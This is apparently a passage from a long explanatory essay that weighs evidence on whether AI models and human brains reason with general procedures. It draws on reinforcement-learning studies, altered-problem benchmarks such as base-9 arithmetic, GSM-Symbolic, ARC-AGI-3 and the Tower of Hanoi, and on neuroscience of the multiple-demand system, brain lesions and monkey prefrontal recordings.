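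Other experiments had less success. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often got more than 69% of the problems right. In almost all cases, they failed at problems that needed two of the skills together, and they scored close to zero on most problems that required a new strategy. But unlike the model in Yuan's experiment, they had not been trained on combining skills.

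*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan's result, as the paper points out. Its models had to solve chains of small algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. If a model had first imitated some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended its skill to chains of three to five parts, but reinforcement learning on the longer chains did not help a model that had only seen the parts separately.

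The length of the chains may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model occasionally gets right. Suppose a model completes each link of a chain 30% of the time. It will complete a two-part chain 9% of the time, so eight attempts have a 53% chance of producing at least one success to reward. For a four-part chain, the chance of success is 0.8% per attempt and 6% over eight attempts. A model may therefore have almost nothing to learn from unless it starts with short chains.

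*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practicing combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practicing the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Thorndike's theory of identical elements can explain this asymmetry, since a combined task contains all the elements of its parts plus the element of combining them.

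### How the behaviours differ between text and code

If the four behaviours in Countdown are general procedures, they should also appear in other kinds of work. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues looked for them in models that solve problems by writing short programs, running them and reading the output (*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, 2026). The best of three models, Qwen3-8B, solved 66.5% of a varied set of puzzles. Verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining each appeared in at least 96% of its answers, and backtracking in 44%. The other two models solved 36.2% and 10.3% of the puzzles and backtracked in 9% and 7% of their answers.

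Payoungkhamdee and colleagues say that backtracking is usually the most common of the four behaviours in ordinary text, whereas in code it was the least common. They did not compare the two directly, and their set-up encouraged planning, which would make subgoals more frequent. Such a difference is still plausible, because someone writing a program has to decide on its parts in advance, and the computer can then try thousands of possibilities without the writer having to describe rejecting each one.

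Reinforcement learning made subgoals and backward chaining rarer in the number game Countdown, but both were nearly universal in the better model's code. The same four behaviours are therefore useful in both settings, as the procedure view predicts, but in very different proportions. A model has to learn when each is worth using, and that knowledge seems specific to the kind of task, as the competence view would predict.

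The same researchers added the behaviours to the examples used to train models to solve mathematics problems with code. After reinforcement learning, the added behaviours raised one model's average score from 44.7% to 49.5% and another's from 51.6% to 52.8%. Qwen3-8B, however, scored 65.6% with them and 74.0% without them. It had already had extensive training in reasoning, and the new examples may have replaced ways of reasoning that worked better for it. A version of Qwen3-8B without that earlier training did benefit.

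### Why laboratories train one skill after another

Companies' training practices are now also used as evidence. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever said today's models are like the first student, but even more so.

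Patel developed the point in an essay the following month. Laboratories spend large sums on training environments that teach models to use web browsers, spreadsheets and other software. Human employees don't need to rehearse every program they might use, because they can learn on the job. Patel argued that most of this training would be pointless if models could do the same, and took the spending as a sign that they can't.

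The description of what laboratories do is largely right, at least for models whose developers publish some details. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent families of models trained with reinforcement learning in many domains. Some developers train on all the domains together, and others train on them one after another, which risks making a model forget earlier skills as it learns later ones.

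The inference from this practice is less secure. Training in a particular skill can be worthwhile even if a model generalises well, just as hospitals want surgeons who have practised the operation, not just intelligent people. It is also much cheaper per user than human training, because every copy of a model has the skill once one copy has learned it. Patel accepted that teaching common skills once saves money, but thought that people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on knowledge specific to one company or situation. That is a fair reply about jobs, but it doesn't show that the training creates only separate skills, since practice in many domains could also teach a model procedures that those domains share.

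Results from Pardinas and colleagues give some support to this last possibility. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model in mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, following instructions and calling software functions. Its score on graduate-level science questions also improved, although science was not among the five domains. Many such questions involve calculation, so the skills may not have transferred very far. The training also made answers 30 to 50% shorter, which may have helped the model finish within the length limit.

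Sutskever's comparison is mainly about efficiency, and a slow learner can still end up with procedures that it uses in many domains.

### From small models to the strongest systems

Nearly all these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. Gandhi et al. and Kim et al. trained models with three billion weights, and Huan et al. trained one with 14 billion. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, has 671 billion.

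Positive results from small models are more likely than negative ones to carry over to larger models. If a small network learns to combine functions and then does so in a new task, this kind of network and training can produce that ability, and a larger network has more capacity to learn it. A small model may fail because it lacks the separate skills it is supposed to combine, or because it succeeds too rarely to learn from the rewards in reinforcement learning, and a larger model may not have these problems.

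The size of an effect can also change as models improve. Priming helped the small Llama model because it rarely checked its results or changed its approach. A leading model probably does both already, and Qwen3-8B got worse when researchers tried to add such behaviours. The four behaviours can therefore be important for learning even if there is little left to gain from teaching them.

The limit that Yue and colleagues found is hardest to test for in the strongest systems. They suggested that larger-scale training, or training in which a model acts and receives feedback over many turns, might overcome it. Checking this requires comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and companies that keep their models' weights private seldom give outsiders access to the earlier version.

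## Tests with altered and unfamiliar problems

Researchers can also look for general procedures without retraining a model, by changing a problem's surface details and keeping its structure. A model that uses a procedure should still succeed, because the same steps lead to the answer, while one that has stored the solutions to familiar problems should fail.

### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this idea to eleven kinds of task. One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so "10" stands for nine. The only change to carrying is that you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 46 and 35, you add 6 and 5 to get eleven, which is nine plus two, so you write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 82, compared with 81 in base 10.

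The table shows some of GPT-4's results in per cent. GPT-4 was the strongest model they tested, and they asked it to think step by step. The last column gives its results on simple questions that checked whether it had understood the change, such as which number comes next in base 9.

| Task | Alteration | Usual version | Altered version | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
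| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Working out what a program prints | Lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Placing three objects on a map | North and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100.0 |
| Placing three objects on a map | East and west swapped | 98.0 | 23.0 | 100.0 |

The two map tasks make the best comparison, because swapping north with south is no harder than swapping east with west. Wu and colleagues suggest that the north-south swap is more familiar to models because some plotting software measures vertical position from the top down. Similarly, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, although 9 is closer to 10. Someone who had mastered the general procedure could apply it to uncommon versions too.

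However, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included sixteen worked examples. There are 5,184 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9, so sixteen examples can't have supplied the answers. They probably helped GPT-4 apply a procedure it already had in some form. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

They also acknowledge that an altered task may be harder than the original. A musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. Sums in base 9 are also slightly longer on average. These differences are too small to explain a fall from 98% to 39%, but even a solver with a sound procedure might lose a few points because of them.

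### An irrelevant remark about kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from a popular collection of school mathematics problems for *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made some questions longer and added irrelevant remarks to others. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

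| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score. Even o1-preview's fall from 96.0% to 92.7% could be due to chance, because a score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original analysis ignored this kind of uncertainty. Mirzadeh and colleagues defended their choice of statistical test but conceded that the differences are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

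The effect of the irrelevant remarks is far too large to be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that models match questions to patterns from their training, in which nearly every number is meant to be used. But o1-preview did well when two relevant conditions were added, so it could evidently carry out longer calculations. It lacked a reliable way to decide which facts to include. A few of the remarks are also confusing. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if" the buyer plans to give some away, and a reader could reasonably suppose the plan is meant to affect the answer.

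### People make similar mistakes

Schoolchildren also use irrelevant numbers to answer questions. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told young pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave an age, usually by adding the two numbers.

Adults have trouble when familiar content disappears from a logical problem. In a task that Peter Wason devised in 1966, four cards show, for example, D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The question is which cards to turn over to check the rule that every D has a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3 or only D. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a problem of the same form, in which they had to check whether drinkers were old enough for beer. Nearly three-quarters got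 it right, although none of them solved the version with letters and numbers. (Some psychologists reply that checking whether people obey a rule is a different task from checking whether a statement is true, so the structure may have changed as well.)

Beliefs also interfere with logical reasoning. In 1983 experiments by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Wu and colleagues found the same tendency in language models, which judged arguments more accurately when the premises were true.

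Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon (1985) disguised the Tower of Hanoi as stories about monsters holding globes. All versions had the same structure, but some took people up to sixteen times as long to solve as others. The researchers attributed much of the difference to how hard the rules were to keep in mind. Once people could apply the rules easily, they usually solved the problem quickly.

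A fall in performance on altered problems doesn't prove that the solver has no general procedure. People who struggle with the monster problems can still set subgoals, but the unfamiliar rules use up the memory they need to do so. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would manage the altered tasks given enough time, though they didn't test anyone. A simpler explanation of the human results, on the competence view, is that people also depend on what they have practised.

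### Proofs without familiar content

Later models do much better on some tests with no familiar content. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on problems in symbolic logic. Letters stand for statements, so facts about the world don't help, and a program checks every step of the proof. On a basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, though both models date from 2025. The best models now do well on several of the basic tasks, but no model solves the hardest ones.

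The models often wrote a proof with a faulty step and then rejected the same step when Arkoudas and Batzoglou showed it to them on its own. They had a procedure for checking inferences but did not use it reliably while writing proofs.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Making a puzzle bigger is another way to alter it while keeping its rules. In June 2025, a group at Apple that included four of the researchers behind the kiwi question tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

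- **Checker jumping:** swap rows of red and blue pieces by sliding them or jumping over a piece of the other colour.
- **River crossing:** get actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- **Blocks world:** rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one at a time.

Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but almost never with eight, which takes 255. Near the size at which they failed, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

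In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. The original version included unsolvable river crossings, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list every move, and some stopped after writing that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

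The criticism about the boat was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed the larger river crossings. They pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only eleven moves. The argument about length is weaker, because by Lawsen's own estimate the models had room to list the moves for twelve or thirteen discs, and most failed before nine. Writing the program also shows less than it seems to, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook programming exercise and a model could have memorised the solution.

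A solver with a perfect method can still make slips, and these add up. If each move is correct with probability $p$, the chance of solving a puzzle with $n$ discs is

$$p^{\,2^n-1}.$$

If a model solves the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 95% of the time, and its moves stay equally reliable, it should solve the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255, about 66% of the time ($0.95^{255/31}$). Claude's actual success rate with eight discs was close to zero, so its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude could make more than a hundred correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. This is odd for a solver that follows one fixed method, but a hundred correct moves are also too many to be luck.

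In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation about length directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the resulting position before asking for more. It still began to fail at about eight discs. Two copies of the model working together had trouble with as few as four discs, and often made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

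River crossing gave the opposite result. On solvable puzzles, Gemini managed even 100 pairs with a boat for four, but it had great difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can come back, again and again. This moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings, and there is almost nothing to keep track of because every actor stays with their own agent. The Tower of Hanoi also follows a short rule, but each move depends on where all the discs are. The contrast suggests that the models could repeat a procedure many times but had trouble keeping track of a changing situation.

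In one such failure, reported in *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model was given a seven-disc puzzle that needs 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, and continued for another forty. At move 63, it incorrectly output that all the discs were in place.

The finding that instructions didn't help is harder to interpret. For the Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues supplied a method that specifies every move, but the models probably knew it already. For checker jumping, they supplied the method of trying each possible move and going back if it led nowhere. This is a weak method, in the sense used for early problem-solving programs, and leaves nearly all the work to the solver. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think very large puzzles with a repeating solution are poor tests of reasoning because they mostly measure bookkeeping.

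Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on river crossing than on the Tower of Hanoi because the web contains fewer examples of river crossing. The competence view would predict this, but Gemini can't have solved the puzzle with 100 pairs by copying unless someone had happened to publish a solution that long.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

Other tests use newly invented problems instead of altering familiar ones. Chollet's ARC puzzles, released in 2019, were the first in a series of such tests called ARC-AGI, which the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. Each puzzle in the original test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, then apply it to a new grid. For example, if every pair shows a shape with a hole and then the same shape with the hole filled in yellow, the solver fills the hole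 in the new grid yellow. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format as the original test but requires several rules or steps at once. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 in the original. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains the change as a move from static problems to ones that require exploration, planning and memory.

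In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. An easy first level lets the player discover how the game works, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score based on how many actions a system takes compared with people, not counting any thinking it does between actions. A system that tries everything until something works will therefore score badly.

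The designers also had a rule for keeping the games different from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. For example, a single 200-line program might replace two programs of 200 lines each. This rule comes close to measuring how much of one solution can be reused in the other. It limits the overlap between finished solutions, but a player can still use the same procedure to find them, for instance by changing one thing at a time and watching what happens.

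Some success on the older tests came from methods that would disappoint supporters of either view. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the original puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. According to the foundation, models that only predict text still do poorly on those puzzles, while reasoning models do well. In July 2026, the foundation reported a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

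The foundation suspects that developers have, deliberately or not, trained their models on very many similar puzzles. Its testers gave grids of plain numbers to Google's Gemini 3 without saying which test they came from or what the numbers meant. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are their colours in ARC. Keeping the test puzzles secret does little to prevent such training from helping if they closely resemble the public ones. But a model that has practised on a million puzzles and then solves a new one has still learned something that applies beyond the puzzles it saw, even if only to other coloured grids.

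### The same model with two harnesses

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. The best AI system in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. On 3 September, the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a different harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models.

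During a game, a model can use what it discovered earlier only if the harness feeds that information back as text. A long game produces more text than a model can handle well, so a context management system is used to select what to keep, shorten or drop. If that system is poor, a model might learn on level two that blue walls are deadly but no longer have that information by level five.

If OpenAI's features only preserved the model's own discoveries, they served as a notebook, and the model's weights contained the procedure for working out a new game. But software that determines when a model stops and summarises, or what it records, supplies part of that procedure. The programmers of the General Problem Solver did something similar when they gave it a ranking of the differences in each puzzle.

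Both the model and the harness contributed to the 99.9% score. The same weights scored 62.7% with software that OpenAI had not designed, so The Next Web's September headline went too far in crediting the harness and not the model. Crediting the weights alone would be just as misleading. Running a weaker model with OpenAI's features would help to separate the two contributions. If its score barely rose, the features would be useful mainly to a model that could already explore a game. If its score rose nearly as much as Astra's, most of the missing procedure would be in the software.

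Whether the procedure is the same in every game matters more for choosing between the two views than where the procedure is. Astra's result is good evidence for some reuse, because the games were designed to have little in common and the system had to learn each one as it played. It is weaker evidence for reuse across domains as different as chess and cooking, because all the games have the same kind of grid and controls, and a system could have learned a skill for exploring such games that doesn't help elsewhere.

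### Research-level problems

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to a September 2026 article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch had published a corrected set in June after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

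Unlike a game without instructions, these problems may require a great deal of existing mathematics, even though each question is new. A model could succeed because it reasons well in general or because it knows more theorems than any one mathematician, and its score doesn't show which. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give an example of how much a model's reasoning and its mathematical knowledge can differ. OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 22% on a set of FrontierMath problems on which teams of mathematicians averaged 19%. On one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's harder tasks, which needs only elementary logic, it scored 6%, while the related model o3 scored 22%.

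Research also includes deciding what to try and whether the results answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. The main agents used Claude Opus 4.8. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

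Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on one answer may judge another harshly. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the agents' successes and failures fit a claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge and an exact way to tell whether they are right. An agent can check whether a program runs or crashes, but it has no comparable way to tell that a well-built experiment addresses the wrong question. The agents may have had a general procedure for checking results that was useless without a clear standard, or they may have practised engineering much more than research.

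## Brain injury, imaging and recordings

Neuroscientists study the brain directly to learn whether the same regions are used in chess and in algebra, which test scores alone can't show. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow while people perform tasks, and can show which regions are active in many of them. Studies of brain injuries can show which regions a task needs, because people who lose such a region also lose the ability to do the task. Electrodes, which researchers use mostly in animals, record the activity of individual cells and can show whether the same pattern recurs in different tasks.

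A brain region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. According to *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021), the brain's language regions become active even when people judge events in pictures without using words. But two people with extensive damage to these regions could still make such judgements, although neither could name a single pictured object aloud. Evidence from injuries also has limits. A stroke can cut the fibres between two healthy regions, so a lost ability may not have depended on the damaged spot.

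### The multiple-demand system

The multiple-demand system is the neuroscientist John Duncan's name for a set of brain regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task, including holding information in mind, suppressing a habitual response and switching attention. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* lists parts of the outer surface of the frontal lobes, the front of the insula (a fold beneath that surface), two frontal areas involved in controlling movement, and a groove in the parietal lobes, towards the back of the head.

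Researchers usually find these regions by comparing brain activity during a hard and an easy version of the same task, such as remembering eight positions in a grid versus four. People see the grid and respond in both versions, so the comparison removes most of the activity due to seeing and responding, but it doesn't remove the effects of greater effort.

Duncan's explanation is that complicated behaviour requires a person to select the parts of a task that matter at each stage and put them together. Some of his evidence comes from experiments in which people with lower fluid intelligence make more mistakes as the number of rules grows, even when they can repeat the rules correctly and only one applies at a time. Rules they know to be irrelevant can also increase their mistakes. If Duncan is right, the system does something close to the subgoal setting in means-ends analysis, and does it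 in every domain.

### Damage and the loss of fluid intelligence

Some patients with damaged frontal lobes have normal IQ scores, which long puzzled researchers. One explanation is that older IQ tests measured fluid intelligence poorly. Another is that comparing frontal patients with other patients is too crude, because the frontal lobes contain many regions with different functions.

Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) measured how much of the multiple-demand system each of 80 patients had lost in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*. Damage to the system predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage elsewhere did not. Language regions lie right beside the system, so damage to them might have caused the loss. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) returned to the same 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*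 to separate the effects of damage to the two systems.

Researchers mapped the multiple-demand system from the brain activity of 63 healthy people doing a grid task, and the language system from that of 220 people reading sentences and lists of nonsense words. Each map gave the share of people who showed activity at each point. If an injury destroyed 10 cubic centimetres of tissue where 30% of people showed multiple-demand activity, it counted as 3 cubic centimetres of damage to that system.

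Nobody had tested the patients before their injuries, so Woolgar and colleagues estimated the patients' earlier fluid intelligence from their age and a word-reading test. They compared this estimate with the patients' current scores on puzzles made of shapes and letters. They also tested the patients' verbal fluency by asking them for as many words as possible beginning with F, A and S. The table gives the correlations between damage and performance, where a negative number means that patients with more damage did worse.

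| Damage to | Change in fluid intelligence | Verbal fluency, after removing the part that intelligence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand system | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Language system | 0.04 | −0.28 |

The opposite patterns in the two columns are good evidence that the systems do different things, because a general effect of large injuries would have lowered both scores. But a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in fluid intelligence loss. Some of the remaining variation is error, because the formula for estimating earlier scores explained only about half of the variation even among healthy people. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia, the loss of language through brain injury, so it can't show what happens when language damage is severe.

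### Disagreements about location

Other studies of brain injuries also link reasoning to limited parts of the brain, but they differ on which parts. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) linked *g* in 241 patients to a frontal and parietal network and the fibres within it. Among the 227 patients in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2023), only those with frontal injuries did worse on Raven's matrices, and injuries on the right had the larger effect.

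Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, gave 247 patients two new tests. In one, they had to recognise that two sets of coloured numbers followed the same rule, such as something increasing from left to right. In the other, they had to decide whether a conclusion followed. For example, if Sarah is smarter than both Diane and Heather, it doesn't follow that Diane is smarter than Heather. Both tests depended on a right frontal network that was also important for Raven's matrices. The procedure view predicts this kind of overlap, although all three are tests of abstract reasoning. Mole and colleagues suggest that a left frontal network may instead help people plan the steps of a task.

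Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, analysed 473 patients and found that low *g* was associated mainly with damage to the left side of the brain. They estimated *g* from a broad set of tests, including naming objects, recalling word lists and judging the angles of lines. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement, since a score that combines so many skills need not depend on the same brain regions as a score on Raven's matrices. But the set included about as many visual tests as verbal ones, so Sozer and colleagues doubt that an excess of verbal tests explains the link with left-sided damage.

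Two of their patients did badly on tests of visual and spatial ability, but for different reasons. One had an injury on the right side of the brain and average *g*. The other had an injury on the left side, and low *g* accounted for the poor scores. Someone who looked only at these tests would have concluded that both patients had lost the same ability.

Conversely, the loss of one widely used ability can be mistaken for a loss of general intelligence. Researchers have tried to find out how much of the difficulty seen in patients with frontal lobe damage has a single source. According to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, María Roca and colleagues found that lower fluid intelligence fully explained patients' poor results in card sorting and some other tests of mental control, but not in multitasking. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence,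 Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients still did worse on verbal fluency and the Stroop task after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. The frontal lobes therefore probably support several forms of control.

### Injuries and the models of *g*

Injuries can also help test explanations of why people's scores correlate. Protzko and Colom (2021) argue in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability* that small injuries to the brain's outer layer impair particular abilities and spare others. A model fails their test if it implies that damage to one ability must lower the rest.

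The mutualism model, in which abilities help each other grow, has this problem. In the earlier example, two abilities that would each reach 10 alone settled at 14.3 together. If an injury destroys one of them, the equation predicts that the other will fall back to 10. A supporter could reply that the help matters only during childhood and that adults keep what they gained, but the equation would then need another term.

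Thomson's sampling model, in which tests draw on many small elements, has a similar problem if the elements are scattered at random through the brain. An injury that destroys 50 of 1,000 elements would destroy about 20 of the 400 that one test uses and 30 of the 600 that another uses, so each test would lose about 5% of its elements. The elements that serve an ability must lie close together for an injury to impair that ability alone. Protzko and Colom think one version of Thomson's model may still hold.

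Protzko and Colom also favour models in which *g* exists alongside more specific abilities, since an injury can damage a specific ability and leave *g* intact. But if *g* is a single cause located in one place, damage there should still lower every score. Their rejection of models in which tests sample mental processes is harder to accept for process overlap theory, because damage to that theory's single-domain processes should cause the local losses they describe.

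### Workspace or procedure

A brain network that every difficult task needs might only hold information while other parts of the brain solve the problem. Damage to it would then make every difficult task harder, even though the network itself contains no method for solving problems.

*Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* (2020) modeled 402 patients' scores and couldn't statistically distinguish *g* from working memory. This fits the workspace explanation well. Duncan's rule experiments fit it less well, because people who could repeat the rules still failed to apply the right one. They needed a way to choose the information relevant at the moment, a process that cooking and algebra could share.

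Written notes could help separate these explanations. If a patient's scores in many domains recovered once the patient had a full record of the rules and earlier steps, the injury had mainly reduced memory. If the patient still didn't use the relevant line of the record, the injury had damaged the process of selecting it.

### Reasoning without language

Language might also be a resource that all reasoning shares, since many people seem to think in words. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who couldn't reliably tell who did what to whom in a simple sentence. They could still subtract a larger number from a smaller one and work out sums with brackets, which also depend on order and structure. So at least these kinds of reasoning don't need intact language in an adult.

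Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, studied 60 people who had had strokes on the left side of the brain and reached a different conclusion. In one test, which requires reasoning, people arranged pictures into a story. Those with aphasia scored 35% and the others 61%. In another, they identified what was missing from a picture, and those with aphasia scored 49% and the others 69%. After adjusting for the size of the stroke and other differences, only the gap on the story test was statistically significant.

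That is weak evidence for a special link with reasoning, because the unadjusted gaps of 26 and 20 points are not very different. The people with aphasia also had much larger strokes, averaging 136 cubic centimetres compared with 32. Adjusting for stroke size doesn't show whether a stroke reached the neighbouring multiple-demand regions.

Baldo and colleagues also describe Chelsea, a woman with untreated hearing loss who first encountered language at 32 and learned only a little of it. She did well on several visual tests but badly on Raven's matrices and the story test. Her case is compatible with Varley's, because language may help people acquire ways of reasoning that later work without it. Growing up without language also cuts a child off from most teaching, so her difficulties may come from missed teaching rather than the lack of language itself.

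Imaging of computer programmers also separates language from reasoning. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, found that reading code relies mainly on the multiple-demand system, even though programs contain words and grammar. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (2020) reports on 15 programmers with at least five years' experience. The regions they used for code overlapped with those for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics, but differed from the language regions.

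Programming, like reading, is too recent to have its own evolved brain region, so programmers must have adapted regions that already did other work. But the smallest volume an fMRI scan can measure usually contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, so code and logic could use different cells in the same place and might still appear as one active region.

### Shared patterns in monkeys' brains

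In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) looked for reuse in the activity of individual cells. They trained two monkeys to judge a coloured shape and look towards one of four corners of a screen. The shapes ranged from bunny-like to T-like.

| Task | Look here | Or here |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Upper left for a bunny | Lower right for a T |
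| Colour, first version | Upper left for green | Lower right for red |
| Colour, second version | Lower left for green | Upper right for red |

The first colour task uses the same judgement as the second colour task and the same eye movements as the shape task. The monkeys got no signal when the task changed and had to work out the new task from their rewards.

The researchers recorded 1,081 cells in five brain regions, including 480 in the lateral prefrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobes. Their main measurement used a classifier, a program that learns to tell from the cells' activity whether the monkey is seeing red or green. If cell A fires more for red and cell B for green, the classifier can label the colour red whenever A is more active than B. If the two cells swap roles in another task, the brain still represents colour, but the old rule gives wrong answers. A classifier that works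 in both tasks is therefore evidence that the same pattern recurs.

A classifier trained on prefrontal cortex activity from either colour task could identify the colour in the other, although the two tasks required different eye movements. Another classifier could identify the direction of the eye movement in both the shape task and the first colour task. In the first colour task, the shared colour pattern appeared about 63 milliseconds before the shared movement pattern, and its strength on a given trial predicted the movement pattern that followed. The brain seems to have joined two existing processes in sequence, one for identifying the colour and one for choosing the eye movement. As the monkeys learned that colour now mattered instead of shape, the colour classifier's accuracy rose from 64% to 69%.

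Reuse was less common elsewhere. The colour pattern carried over only weakly and late in three other regions, and not detectably in the fifth. Sharing parts can make tasks interfere with each other, so a brain may benefit from both shared and separate patterns. Artificial networks that learn several tasks also reuse parts.

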